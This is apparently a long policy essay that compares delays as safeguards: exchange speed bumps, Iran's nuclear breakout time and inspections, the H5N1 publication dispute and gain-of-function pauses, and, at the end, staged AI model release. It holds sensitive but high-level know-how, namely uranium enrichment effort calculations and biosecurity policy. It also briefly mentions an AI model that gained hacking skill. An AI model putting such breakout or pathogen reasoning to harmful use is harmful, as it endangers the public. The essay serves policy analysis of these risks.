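In 2019 the US exchange Cboe EDGA proposed a 4-millisecond delay for orders that would trade immediately. The delay targeted traders who see prices change in Chicago, where futures on the whole stock market trade, and rush orders to New Jersey for the related shares. The signal takes 7.75 milliseconds over ordinary fibre and 4.005 milliseconds over a microwave link, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020).

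A 4-millisecond delay would give a market maker using fibre about a quarter of a millisecond to withdraw an outdated quote, because news arrives by fibre 3.745 milliseconds later than by the faster route. One critic asked how the delay could help when the news takes more than 4 milliseconds to arrive, but the delay only has to exceed the difference between the two routes' travel times.

The arithmetic works only if the fast traders use microwave links and the market makers use fibre, and the SEC said that Cboe had given no evidence of this. Cboe had also not estimated how much of its trading involved latency arbitrage, and it supplied charts for six securities without explaining why it had chosen them. It wanted to delay orders for every share on the exchange, including those with no related futures contract in Chicago. For price changes that began in New Jersey, the fast traders' lead would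 presumably be much smaller than 4 milliseconds, and market makers could use the rest of the delay to watch trades elsewhere and withdraw their quotes.

Many people posting quotes might not have benefited either, because an investor who couldn't react within 4 milliseconds would still have an outdated price on display after faster market makers had withdrawn theirs. Cboe replied that brokers' software could react in time, but it gave no evidence of that software's cost or performance. The SEC also objected that market makers would get the advantage without having to offer better prices in return.

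### Are quotes less reliable if their owners can withdraw them?

Opponents of EDGA's plan compared it to "last look", a practice in currency trading in which a dealer sees an order before deciding whether to honour the quoted price. Cboe replied that its market makers would not see an order until the delay had ended. That is true, but a market maker doesn't need to see the order if it can see the rest of the same purchase on other exchanges.

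Cboe's other replies were stronger. Its data suggested that prices are usually fairly stable just after a trade, so most quotes would still be there 4 milliseconds later. It also proposed marking EDGA's quotes as unprotected, which would let other exchanges trade at worse prices without first sending orders to EDGA.

Supporters added that a broker could send the EDGA order first and the others 4 milliseconds later, so that they all traded at the same time. This is easier with a fixed delay than with a random one like Alpha's, where the broker's timing could be off by up to 2 milliseconds. Alpha has since switched to a fixed delay of 1 millisecond (TSX, 2023). Critics answered that the market could move while a broker held back the other orders, and that the method would fail if several exchanges adopted similar delays.

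Evidence from Canada partly supports both sides. Traders told the Ontario Securities Commission that fewer of their orders on Alpha were going through, especially when they sent orders to several exchanges at once. Cboe cited Alpha's own figures suggesting that retail and institutional orders still traded at high rates when brokers had adjusted to the delay.

### Published quotes and options

In 2016 the SEC dismissed the worry about unreliable quotes at IEX because IEX repriced only hidden orders. In 2020 the SEC let IEX reprice published orders too, if the traders who placed them opted in. IEX's software monitors other exchanges for signs that a price is about to change and updates the order while the coil is still delaying incoming orders. The published price can therefore disappear before an order reaches it, as on Alpha, but at IEX a fixed formula determines when this happens.

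According to Rosenbaum, the main evidence for that decision was that 24% of IEX's trading took place when the software detected an imminent price change. Those moments made up only 0.007% of the day, or about 1.6 seconds of a six-and-a-half-hour trading session. Another appeals court accepted in 2022 that only traders with extremely fast equipment could time their orders so precisely. Some of the trades in those moments may still have come from ordinary investors, because a large purchase spread over several exchanges can itself cause the price change that the software detects.

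In September 2025 the SEC approved a similar system for options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. A change in one share's price can require a market maker to update hundreds or thousands of related options. On IEX's options exchange, market makers can tell IEX in advance to cancel or reprice their outdated quotes. Citadel Securities objected that cancelling quotes would harm investors and benefit only IEX's shareholders and a few market makers, as Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reports. It asked a court to overturn the approval.

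The court upheld the SEC's decision on 29 May 2026. IEX had estimated that its system would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, or under a quarter of a second. For some options it was as high as 0.2%, or about 47 seconds. Citadel argued that the share of orders affected was a better measure than the share of time. The court replied that a system that stopped more latency arbitrage would also affect more orders, so a high share could mean the system was working. That is a fair objection to counting all orders together, but counting only ordinary investors' orders would avoid it.

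The court only had to decide whether the SEC's conclusions were reasonable, and it relied heavily on the SEC's expertise and on letters from market makers. It had no trading results to examine because the options exchange had not yet opened. OPRA (2026), which distributes options prices, said trading was planned to start on 2 October 2026.

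## Iran's nuclear programme: an agreement built around a year of warning

In July 2015 Iran agreed to keep its nuclear programme small enough that making the material for one bomb would take about a year. The other parties were the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. They relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, to warn them if Iran broke the agreement. The delay lasted only as long as Iran accepted it, whereas a stock exchange can impose a delay on everyone who trades there.

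### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The isotope useful for a bomb, uranium-235, makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and at least 90% of weapons-grade uranium. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, puts the amount needed at about 27 kg in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*.

To make a bomb, a country with 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium still has to turn the uranium from a gas into metal, shape the core, build the explosive device around it and fit the result to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) reports that former US officials expected these steps to take about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two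 years to build a bomb.

Governments still had good reason to treat producing the material as the deadline. Enrichment on this scale takes large plants that inspectors can watch (an advantage Toner expects AI regulators to lose), while a country can hide the later steps much more easily. The enrichment plant was therefore close to Aragon's critical detection point, the last point at which an alarm leaves enough time to respond.

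### Fewer machines and less uranium

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes. In July 2015 it had more than 19,000 installed, about 10,200 of them in use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. (JCPOA stands for Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the agreement's official name.)

USIP's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015) reproduces the full text of the agreement. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with at most 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model, the IR-1. For fifteen years, it could not enrich above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of gas at that level. It had about 10,000 kg before the deal, according to Senator Manchin's office's *Overview of the Iran Deal*. Iran also agreed to stop enriching at its underground Fordow plant and to rebuild a reactor that could have produced plutonium, the other possible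 bomb material. In return, the UN, the EU and the United States lifted their nuclear sanctions.

The limits on enrichment level and stockpile matter because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. In natural uranium, about one atom in 143 is uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment it is one in 27, and at 20% it is one in 5. A country with uranium at 3.67% has already removed most of the unwanted atoms. Reaching 20% takes about 90% of the total effort, so a stock at 20% would have given Iran a large head start.

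### Calculating the year

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* assumes that one bomb takes 4,000 SWU if Iran starts from natural uranium, and that each IR-1 produces 0.79 SWU a year. Breakout time is then

4,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.79) = 1.0 year

This leaves out the 300 kg of low-enriched gas that Iran could keep. The same source estimates that 1,053 kg of such gas, plus another 955 SWU, would be enough for a bomb. The permitted 300 kg is 28.5% of that, and it would take 272 SWU to finish enriching it. Producing the other 71.5% of the bomb's material from natural uranium would take 2,860 SWU. The total is 3,132 SWU, which would take 9.4 months.

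Other estimates differ in both inputs. Heinonen uses 5,000 SWU because the IAEA assumes more uranium per bomb. Another analysis from the Washington Institute reports that the US government assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year for each IR-1, while Iran claimed 0.66. The last three rows below scale the stockpile adjustment up to 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium.

| Work for one bomb | Yearly output per IR-1 | From natural uranium only | Using the 300 kg first |
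|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 SWU | 0.79 SWU | 12.0 months | 9.4 months |
| 5,000 SWU | 1.0 SWU | 11.9 months | 10.0 months |
| 5,000 SWU | 0.79 SWU | 15.0 months | 12.7 months |
| 5,000 SWU | 0.66 SWU | 18.0 months | 15.2 months |

"About a year" reasonably summarises this range, but it could be off by several months. The last column probably exaggerates the effect of the stockpile, because Heinonen estimated that even 500 kg would save Iran only one or two months at a slightly larger plant.

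Cutting the stockpile added more to the time Iran would need to produce material for a bomb than cutting the number of centrifuges did. In late 2015 Iran had 8,306 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, and about 9,000 centrifuges could have enriched part of it into enough material for a bomb in 1.6 months. With 5,060 centrifuges and the same stockpile, it would have taken 2.9 months. Most of the remaining increase, to between nine months and a year, came from removing the uranium.

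### Why the delay depended on inspectors

As with a vault, only the time left after detection is useful. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect that a country has diverted enough material for a bomb:

| Material | Detection goal | Time to turn it into metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 1 month | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a compound |
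| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 3 months | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 1 year | 3 to 12 months |

The IAEA's detection goals roughly follow its conversion times, which it kept in the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary. But a country with highly enriched uranium could finish the metal parts for a weapon in a week or two, so the IAEA could meet its one-month goal and still detect the diversion after the parts were made. The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium would have been far too slow in 2015, when Iran could have enriched its stock to weapons grade in under two months.

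The agreement therefore gave inspectors much more than the usual access. They could visit the main enrichment plant at Natanz every day and install instruments that measured enrichment continuously and seals that reported tampering electronically. They could also track uranium ore for 25 years and the main moving parts of centrifuges for 20. If they suspected an undeclared site, Iran had up to 24 days to resolve the matter. It had 14 days to reach an arrangement with the IAEA, the parties to the agreement then had 7 to advise, and Iran had 3 more to comply.

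Heinonen expected inspectors to notice an open violation within about two weeks. A concealed one could take three months to detect, because laboratories need at least two months to analyse dust and swabs from a plant and another month to check a suspicious result. The table adds the agreement's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, on the assumption that nobody extends a deadline.

| Step after Iran secretly starts enriching at a known plant | Days needed | Total days |
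|---|---|---|
| Laboratories analyse the first samples | 60 | 60 |
| Laboratories check a second set and Iran explains itself | 30 | 90 |
| The IAEA's board takes formal action | 14 | 104 |
| The parties go through the dispute procedure | 35 | 139 |
| The UN Security Council has its vote and sanctions return | 30 | 169 |

With a breakout time of two or three months, Iran could have had enough material for a weapon by the time the second set of results arrived. A breakout time of a year would leave governments more than six months after sanctions returned. Heinonen expected there to be only three or four months for action, which fits the breakout time of seven or eight months he had calculated from the terms under discussion before the deal.

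The sanctions procedure, known as snapback, was hard to block because the Security Council had to vote to keep sanctions lifted, and a single veto from a permanent member would bring them back. Governments could also use the year of warning to negotiate, gather intelligence or prepare a military strike. All of these responses aim to stop Iran from getting a bomb and would not protect anyone once it had one, whereas a software patch works even after attackers learn about the flaw.

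### The dispute over the agreement

Critics objected that the limits would expire. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015) lists the one-year breakout time among the provisions that would last ten years. Iran intended to expand its centrifuge programme rapidly after that, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long Term Enrichment Plan* (2016). Heinonen cites estimates that Iran's newest centrifuges could do ten to twenty times the work of an IR-1. At ten times the output, 5,060 machines would need about five weeks instead of a year to produce enough material for a bomb. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* examined whether Iran could reach a breakout time of four weeks, which it treated as in effect a weapons capability,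 without violating the deal.

Another weakness was that Iran stored its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) points out that North Korea had reversed similar measures faster than expected. Analysts could not find a way to disable centrifuges that would take Iran more than six months to undo. If Iran began a one-year breakout and doubled its working centrifuges after six months, it would do the remaining half of the work in three months and finish in nine months instead of twelve.

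The calculation also covers only known plants. US intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret ones. Heinonen lists several programmes that outsiders were slow to find, including Syria's reactor and North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant. If Iran used a secret site, most of the year could pass before anyone raised an alarm.

Finally, the agreement didn't settle what governments would do if sanctions failed. The text also records Iran's position that it could stop complying if sanctions returned, so using the main penalty would give Iran a reason to abandon the limits that provided the delay.

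Defenders replied that nobody could completely prevent a country that already knew how to build a bomb from building one. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* describes the realistic aim as making the attempt difficult and unattractive. Defenders also argued that Iran was unlikely to risk war for a single untested bomb, and by the Wisconsin Project's figures, making five bombs from natural uranium would take five years. A secret programme would need its own supply of uranium and centrifuges, and inspectors were monitoring the sources of both. The agreement also limited advanced centrifuges in years 11 to 13, so breakout time would not fall sharply as soon as year ten ended.

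The deal's defenders were right that a year was a pessimistic estimate of how long Iran would need to build a usable weapon, and that the deal made secret enrichment harder, though nobody can measure by how much. Their answer to concerns about the limits expiring was weaker, because it assumed relations with Iran would improve enough within ten or fifteen years that a short breakout time would no longer matter.

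### What happened after the United States left

The limits did not last as long as planned. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although Iran was complying. In January 2019, US intelligence agencies still put the breakout time at about a year.

Iran announced its first breaches on 8 May 2019, according to JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019). Iran exceeded the stockpile limit on 1 July and planned further steps every sixty days unless the remaining parties made up for the US sanctions. The Arms Control Association saw this as bargaining, because Iran told the IAEA about each step in advance and could reverse the steps.

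Later estimates come from the Arms Control Association (2021), Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

| Date | Estimated breakout time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the negotiations | 2 to 3 months | Arms Control Association |
| January 2019 | About 12 months | Arms Control Association, citing US intelligence |
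| February 2020 | 3.8 months (range 3.1 to 4.6) | Albright and Burkhard |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
| December 2020 | 3 to 4 months | Arms Control Association |
| November 2024 | 1 week or less | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation |

Inspectors had verified the limits, and even a US administration hostile to the deal accepted the estimate, so the delay was real. But it depended on Iran accepting limits in exchange for sanctions relief. Iran kept to the limits for a time after the relief stopped, then began exceeding them in July 2019, and within eight months most of the year of warning was gone. A longer breakout time would have taken Iran longer to undo, but it would not have preserved the agreement.

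Iran announced its breaches in these years, so the other parties knew about them but were slow to respond. The agreement's procedure could restore UN sanctions in 65 days, but the sanctions returned only in September 2025, more than six years after the first breach. The remaining parties were presumably reluctant to punish Iran for leaving an agreement that the United States had broken first, and to give up hope of reviving it.

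Iran's gradual breaches gave defenders no obvious moment to act. Since April 2021 Iran has stockpiled uranium enriched to 60%, a level that takes more than 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*. By August 2022 it had 55.6 kg at that level. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) concluded that Iran had "effectively broken out slowly". Olli Heinonen had warned of such a "creep-out" before the agreement was signed.

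Inspectors were losing access over the same period. Crisis Group reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that Iran's refusal to let the agency reach its monitoring equipment was damaging "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors need this unbroken record to account for every batch of uranium and every centrifuge. Renewed access can't fully repair a gap in the record, because centrifuges that Iran built during the gap could be anywhere. Inspectors were therefore less certain to detect a breakout, even as the time Iran needed for one was shrinking.

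### After the strikes of June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Until then the IAEA had inspected sites in Iran almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran then stopped inspectors from visiting the bombed sites. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, the IAEA (2025) told its board. But the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) says that Iran allowed no inspections in the period before the board's September 2026 meeting.

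A second war began on 28 February 2026 with US and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but talks on new nuclear limits made no progress. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and inspectors visited only the power plant at Bushehr, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

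The main uncertainty is what happened to the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% that Iran had before the strikes, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in 2026 that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of it was still intact. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month. After five months without access, it called verification "long overdue", according to Daily Sabah's *UN watchdog urges Iran to allow overdue uranium verification*. By November 2026 it had gone about 17 months without access, and Grossi reported that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its uranium.

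Iran would also need a much smaller plant to finish the enrichment. If less than a tenth of the 5,000 SWU remains, one bomb would take less than 500 SWU. Heinonen rates Iran's IR-2m centrifuge at 5 SWU a year, so 200 of them could do that work in six months or less. The defenders' argument that Iran wouldn't break out for a single bomb is weaker now that Iran may have material for ten.

The strikes may nevertheless have set Iran back. On 28 October Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). If Iran has few working centrifuges left, its breakout time could be longer than the week or less of 2024. But the IAEA can't check for centrifuges elsewhere, and an Iranian deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors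 would not return to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The 2015 calculation used the number of working centrifuges, their output and the size of the uranium stock, and inspectors can no longer verify any of these.

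## Bird flu research: delayed publication and pauses in the work

Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges because enrichment needs large plants, but in biology the scarce ingredient can be a few pages of results, which nobody can withdraw after publication. In 2011 a US advisory board tried to keep details out of two flu papers permanently, and flu researchers then paused the experiments behind them. The board changed its mind within months, so its advice only delayed publication of the details.

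### Two papers on H5N1

In the early 2000s, more than 60% of people known to have caught H5N1 bird flu died, but the virus rarely passed from one person to another. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, two laboratories set out to find genetic changes that would let the virus spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. Ron Fouchier led the work at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Each team produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

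Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts. By the time the question of secrecy came up, anyone interested knew that it could be done. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's sent one to *Nature*.

The journals' editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, to review both papers. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, withholding the results of approved, publicly funded research at that stage had no precedent. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board voted unanimously against full publication. On 20 December the board advised the journals to print the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the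 experiments. Its chair, Paul Keim, called the worst-case scenarios "just enormous" in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

The board mainly feared a deliberate attack. It also worried that publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely, according to Butler and Ledford in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, objected that knowledge of the virus could be essential for developing treatments quickly.

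### Why selective sharing proved hard

The board did not mean to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Authorised researchers were to get the full papers while the public got shortened ones, which would have given defenders access first. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, said in Canadian Poultry's *The U.S. Asks Journals Not to Publish Avian Influenza Studies* that he was discussing how to arrange this.

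No system existed for sharing the results only with approved readers. More than three months later, NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) still described a "pressing need" for one and mentioned complex questions, many of them legal. A flu virus has no equivalent of the software vendor, who is the obvious first recipient of news about a flaw because the vendor can repair it for everyone. Those who could use the results included health officials in countries where H5N1 was endemic, so by approving readers the United States would have decided which foreign governments could see information about a disease in their own poultry. The board feared that other countries would see the United States as hoarding health data and would cooperate less on flu.

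Any list of people allowed to see the details would also have left out scientists nobody had thought of. *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011) quotes the virologist Vincent Racaniello, who argued that unknown scientists with a fresh view often do the best experiments. If the list had been long enough to include them, the details would probably have leaked, as they do from software embargoes with many members. Without a workable list, the board had to choose between showing the details to everyone or to almost nobody.

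### The board changes its mind

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. Both then revised their papers. When the board met again on 29 and 30 March, it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes.

The majority concluded that the papers would not help anyone misuse the work soon, because the altered viruses didn't appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New field data also suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance and the choice of vaccine strains. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper did enable misuse in the near term, that the laboratory mutations might not match those arising in nature, and that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before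 it spread. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board used the delay to reassess the danger, which was useful because defenders need to know whether a threat is real, but nobody gained a new vaccine or a better surveillance network between December and June. The delay did little harm, since the papers had been due in March anyway. Even after four months, a WHO meeting and a classified briefing, a third of the board still disagreed with the rest about whether one of the papers was dangerous.

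### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals for 60 days. They also stopped experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that they extended the pause by almost eight months. Three leading researchers then called for work to resume, saying the conditions for it "have been met in some countries". The signatories ended the pause a year after announcing it.

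Withholding the papers kept information from a possible attacker, while the pause made an accident in the signatories' own laboratories less likely. Somebody had to write better rules to reduce the risk after work resumed.

The board judged that both teams had already worked under rigorous laboratory safety conditions, and it recommended a review of the rules in case altered viruses needed stricter ones. In late March 2012, the US government issued a policy requiring agencies to check the research they funded for potential misuse. The board attributed this policy partly to a principle it had set out earlier and partly to the urgency of the H5N1 dispute. Without the dispute, the government would probably still have issued a similar policy, but later. Because the policy came only two months into the pause, the publicity may have contributed more to it than the halt in experiments did.

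No vaccine or surveillance programme appears to have come from the pause. The public health benefits the board listed were supposed to come from publishing the results and acting on them, which a pause could only postpone.

### Pauses in US funding

The next pause followed accidents involving anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in US government laboratories. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned, describes how the Obama administration stopped funding certain experiments in 2014. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Officials used the time to study the risks and benefits, and the pause ended three years later, in 2017, with new guidance on how to review such projects before funding them.

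President Trump ordered another halt in May 2025. The following month, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told researchers how the halt would apply. The University of Maine explained to its staff that NIH would terminate support for dangerous work in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspend the rest until a new policy was in place. The suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics questioned whether the halt covered the right research.

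The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than 14 months and is dated 20 July. It turns part of the pause into a ban by forbidding federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the results could seriously harm society. For borderline projects, it replaces the pause with something closer to licensing, in which an independent body reviews each project, normally within 90 days, to make sure that it stays outside the ban.

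NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end when the review body exists and agencies have issued guidance. One passage gives agencies 120 days for this, which would end on 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, which would end on 16 January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the suspension as in force in mid-November.

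According to Huxiu, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. After eighteen months of waiting, there was therefore still no clear rule. Much of the burden fell on researchers working against disease, who are closer to defenders than attackers.

### What Kevin Esvelt would delay

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, makes the most detailed case for restricting this kind of knowledge. Esvelt proposes delaying the discovery and publication of viruses that could cause a pandemic while governments build systems to detect outbreaks and protect people from infection. The delay would cover a small group of experiments meant to show that a virus could spread widely among humans. He would ban them by treaty, as countries have banned nuclear tests, and leave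 the rest of virology alone.

He estimates that about 30,000 people with doctorates have the skill to assemble some viruses from a published genome and commercially made DNA, but they don't know which virus would cause a new pandemic. If a well-meaning laboratory identified one and published its genome, thousands of people would gain the ability to start a pandemic, and no later decision could reverse that. Esvelt (2021) had told the US Congress that, as far as anyone knew, no one yet had access to a weapon that could do this. If that is right, the H5N1 papers of 2012 didn't provide one, which supports the board's majority.

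Supporters of identifying these viruses hope to stop them from jumping from animals to people. Esvelt counters that nature probably holds more than a hundred viruses capable of causing a pandemic for every severe pandemic that occurs in a century, so a given virus has at most about a 1% chance of causing one in a century, or 0.01% a year. If the chance that somebody deliberately releases an identified virus is 1% a year, he calculates, identifying it would lead to about a hundred deaths for each life it could save.

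The 1% is Esvelt's guess, based on people such as Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist who ran the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Even if the guess were fifty times too high, the expected harm would still be twice the benefit. The benefit estimate is easier to dispute, because it counts only preventing that one virus from jumping to humans. Esvelt believes these experiments contribute nothing to vaccines or antiviral drugs, whereas most of the NSABB thought the H5N1 results might help in choosing vaccine strains.

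Esvelt has also delayed publishing his own work. In 2013 he thought of a way to build a gene drive, which spreads an engineered trait through a wild species over many generations. He told nobody until he was confident that defenders would have the advantage. A gene drive spreads slowly, is easy to detect, and can be overwritten by a second one. His team tested the overwriting in its first experiment and published only because it worked, so the delay lasted until a remedy was ready, as in a good software embargo.

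If a remedy is feasible but unfinished, he again recommends keeping quiet about the threat while developing the remedy. If no remedy is in sight, he would never publish. For pandemic viruses in general, he wants restrictions to last until reliable means of containment exist throughout the world. He sets no date for this, so the delay could last for decades.

One of Esvelt's proposals might ease the problem of selective sharing. A scientist who discovered a dangerous sequence would report it privately to the operators of a screening system for DNA orders. They would add it to their database among many harmless decoys, and the system would block suspicious orders without revealing which sequence was the real threat. The screeners would be the only defenders who needed to know. Esvelt co-founded SecureDNA, which builds such a system, so he has an interest in its adoption. The proposal would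 not help vaccine researchers, who would need to know what the threat was.

### The case against waiting

The most common objection is that restrictions delay defenders too. ASM, the American microbiologists' society, said the 2026 policy would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also warned of weaker preparedness. These are forecasts, and nobody has measured how much any of the pauses reduced protection. The objection is convincing for the paused tuberculosis projects, but less so for a search for new pandemic viruses if health agencies can't yet act on the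 results, as the NSABB's dissenters argued about H5N1.

The NSABB noted that both teams had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories would probably try similar experiments. Fouchier and Kawaoka had reached similar results at about the same time, which suggests that suppressing one paper would not have kept the finding secret for long. US funding rules also don't bind laboratories abroad or companies that use their own money.

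Esvelt answers that a ban needs to stop only reputable scientists. Most terrorists can't do original research. A rogue state could, but it could also fake its data, so others would doubt its claims until somebody confirmed them. By his count, fewer than a dozen powerful countries have funded searches for pandemic viruses, which makes an agreement at least conceivable. His argument is weaker for a capable group that does its own research and doesn't need others to believe the results.

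### Response times in biology and in software

As with a software patch, designing a vaccine is the quick part. Esvelt writes that scientists can do it within 24 hours of sequencing a virus. Testing, approval, manufacture and distribution take most of the time, and US and G7 plans aim to have a vaccine within 100 days. In the 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced the Omicron variant of Covid-19, it infected about a quarter of people in the United States and as many as half in Europe. A virus released in several airports at once would spread even faster.

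Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections doubled every three days, for example, a response that started ten days sooner would face about a tenth as many cases. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater at the 328 US ports of entry, at a cost of under $1 billion a year. He would also give powered respirators to the roughly 34 million workers, about 10% of the US population, who supply food, water, energy, policing and healthcare. In 2022 nobody had developed a respirator that met his requirements, although he thought doing so needed no scientific breakthrough. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, also propose better ventilation and germicidal lights, which owners would have to install building by building.

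| Defence | Time needed | Must defenders know the specific threat first? |
|---|---|---|
| Software patch | 30 to 90 days under current disclosure deadlines, plus installation | Yes |
| First 100,000 diagnostic tests | 10 days (Esvelt's target) | Yes |
| New vaccine | 100 days (US and G7 target), plus distribution | Yes |
| Screening of DNA orders | 8 to 11 months from NIH's guidance of November 2026 to its deadlines | Only to update the list |
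| Respirators for essential workers | Not yet developed in 2022 | No |
| Ventilation and germicidal lights | Months or years | No |

A short defender-first window like the one for Claude Mythos suits the first row. The slowest biological defences would take longer to build than such a window allows, but they don't need one, because a ventilation system works against viruses that nobody has identified yet. Governments can start on these defences now, without waiting for a dangerous paper or AI model.

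Leicht and Phillips-Robins apply this argument to AI. Mythos became good at hacking because it was trained to write software, and they expect something similar in biology, where the leading AI companies are training models to do research that could also help people make weapons. If a government's only response is to review each model before release, it will have to hold a dangerous one back until the defences are built, and it would be under pressure to either ban the model or accept the risk. They therefore want the defences in place beforehand, though they consider perfect protection against pathogens nearly impossible.

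They also worry that the warning may never come. Without a rule that requires disclosure, a company that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell a government that had just banned a competitor's product. Officials would then lose the time they needed to prepare.

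## GPT-2: releasing a language model in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI, then a small research lab, withheld its language model GPT-2. It published a much weaker version first and took almost nine months to release the rest. OpenAI pointed out that biologists and computer security researchers had long debated what they should publish. AI researchers were not in the habit of doing so, and usually put a trained model online along with its paper so that others could check and extend the work.

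### The announcement and the four releases

GPT-2 can write whole passages by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a coherent news story with an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, producing abusive or fake social media posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. People already did all of this by hand, and OpenAI feared that language models would make it much cheaper.

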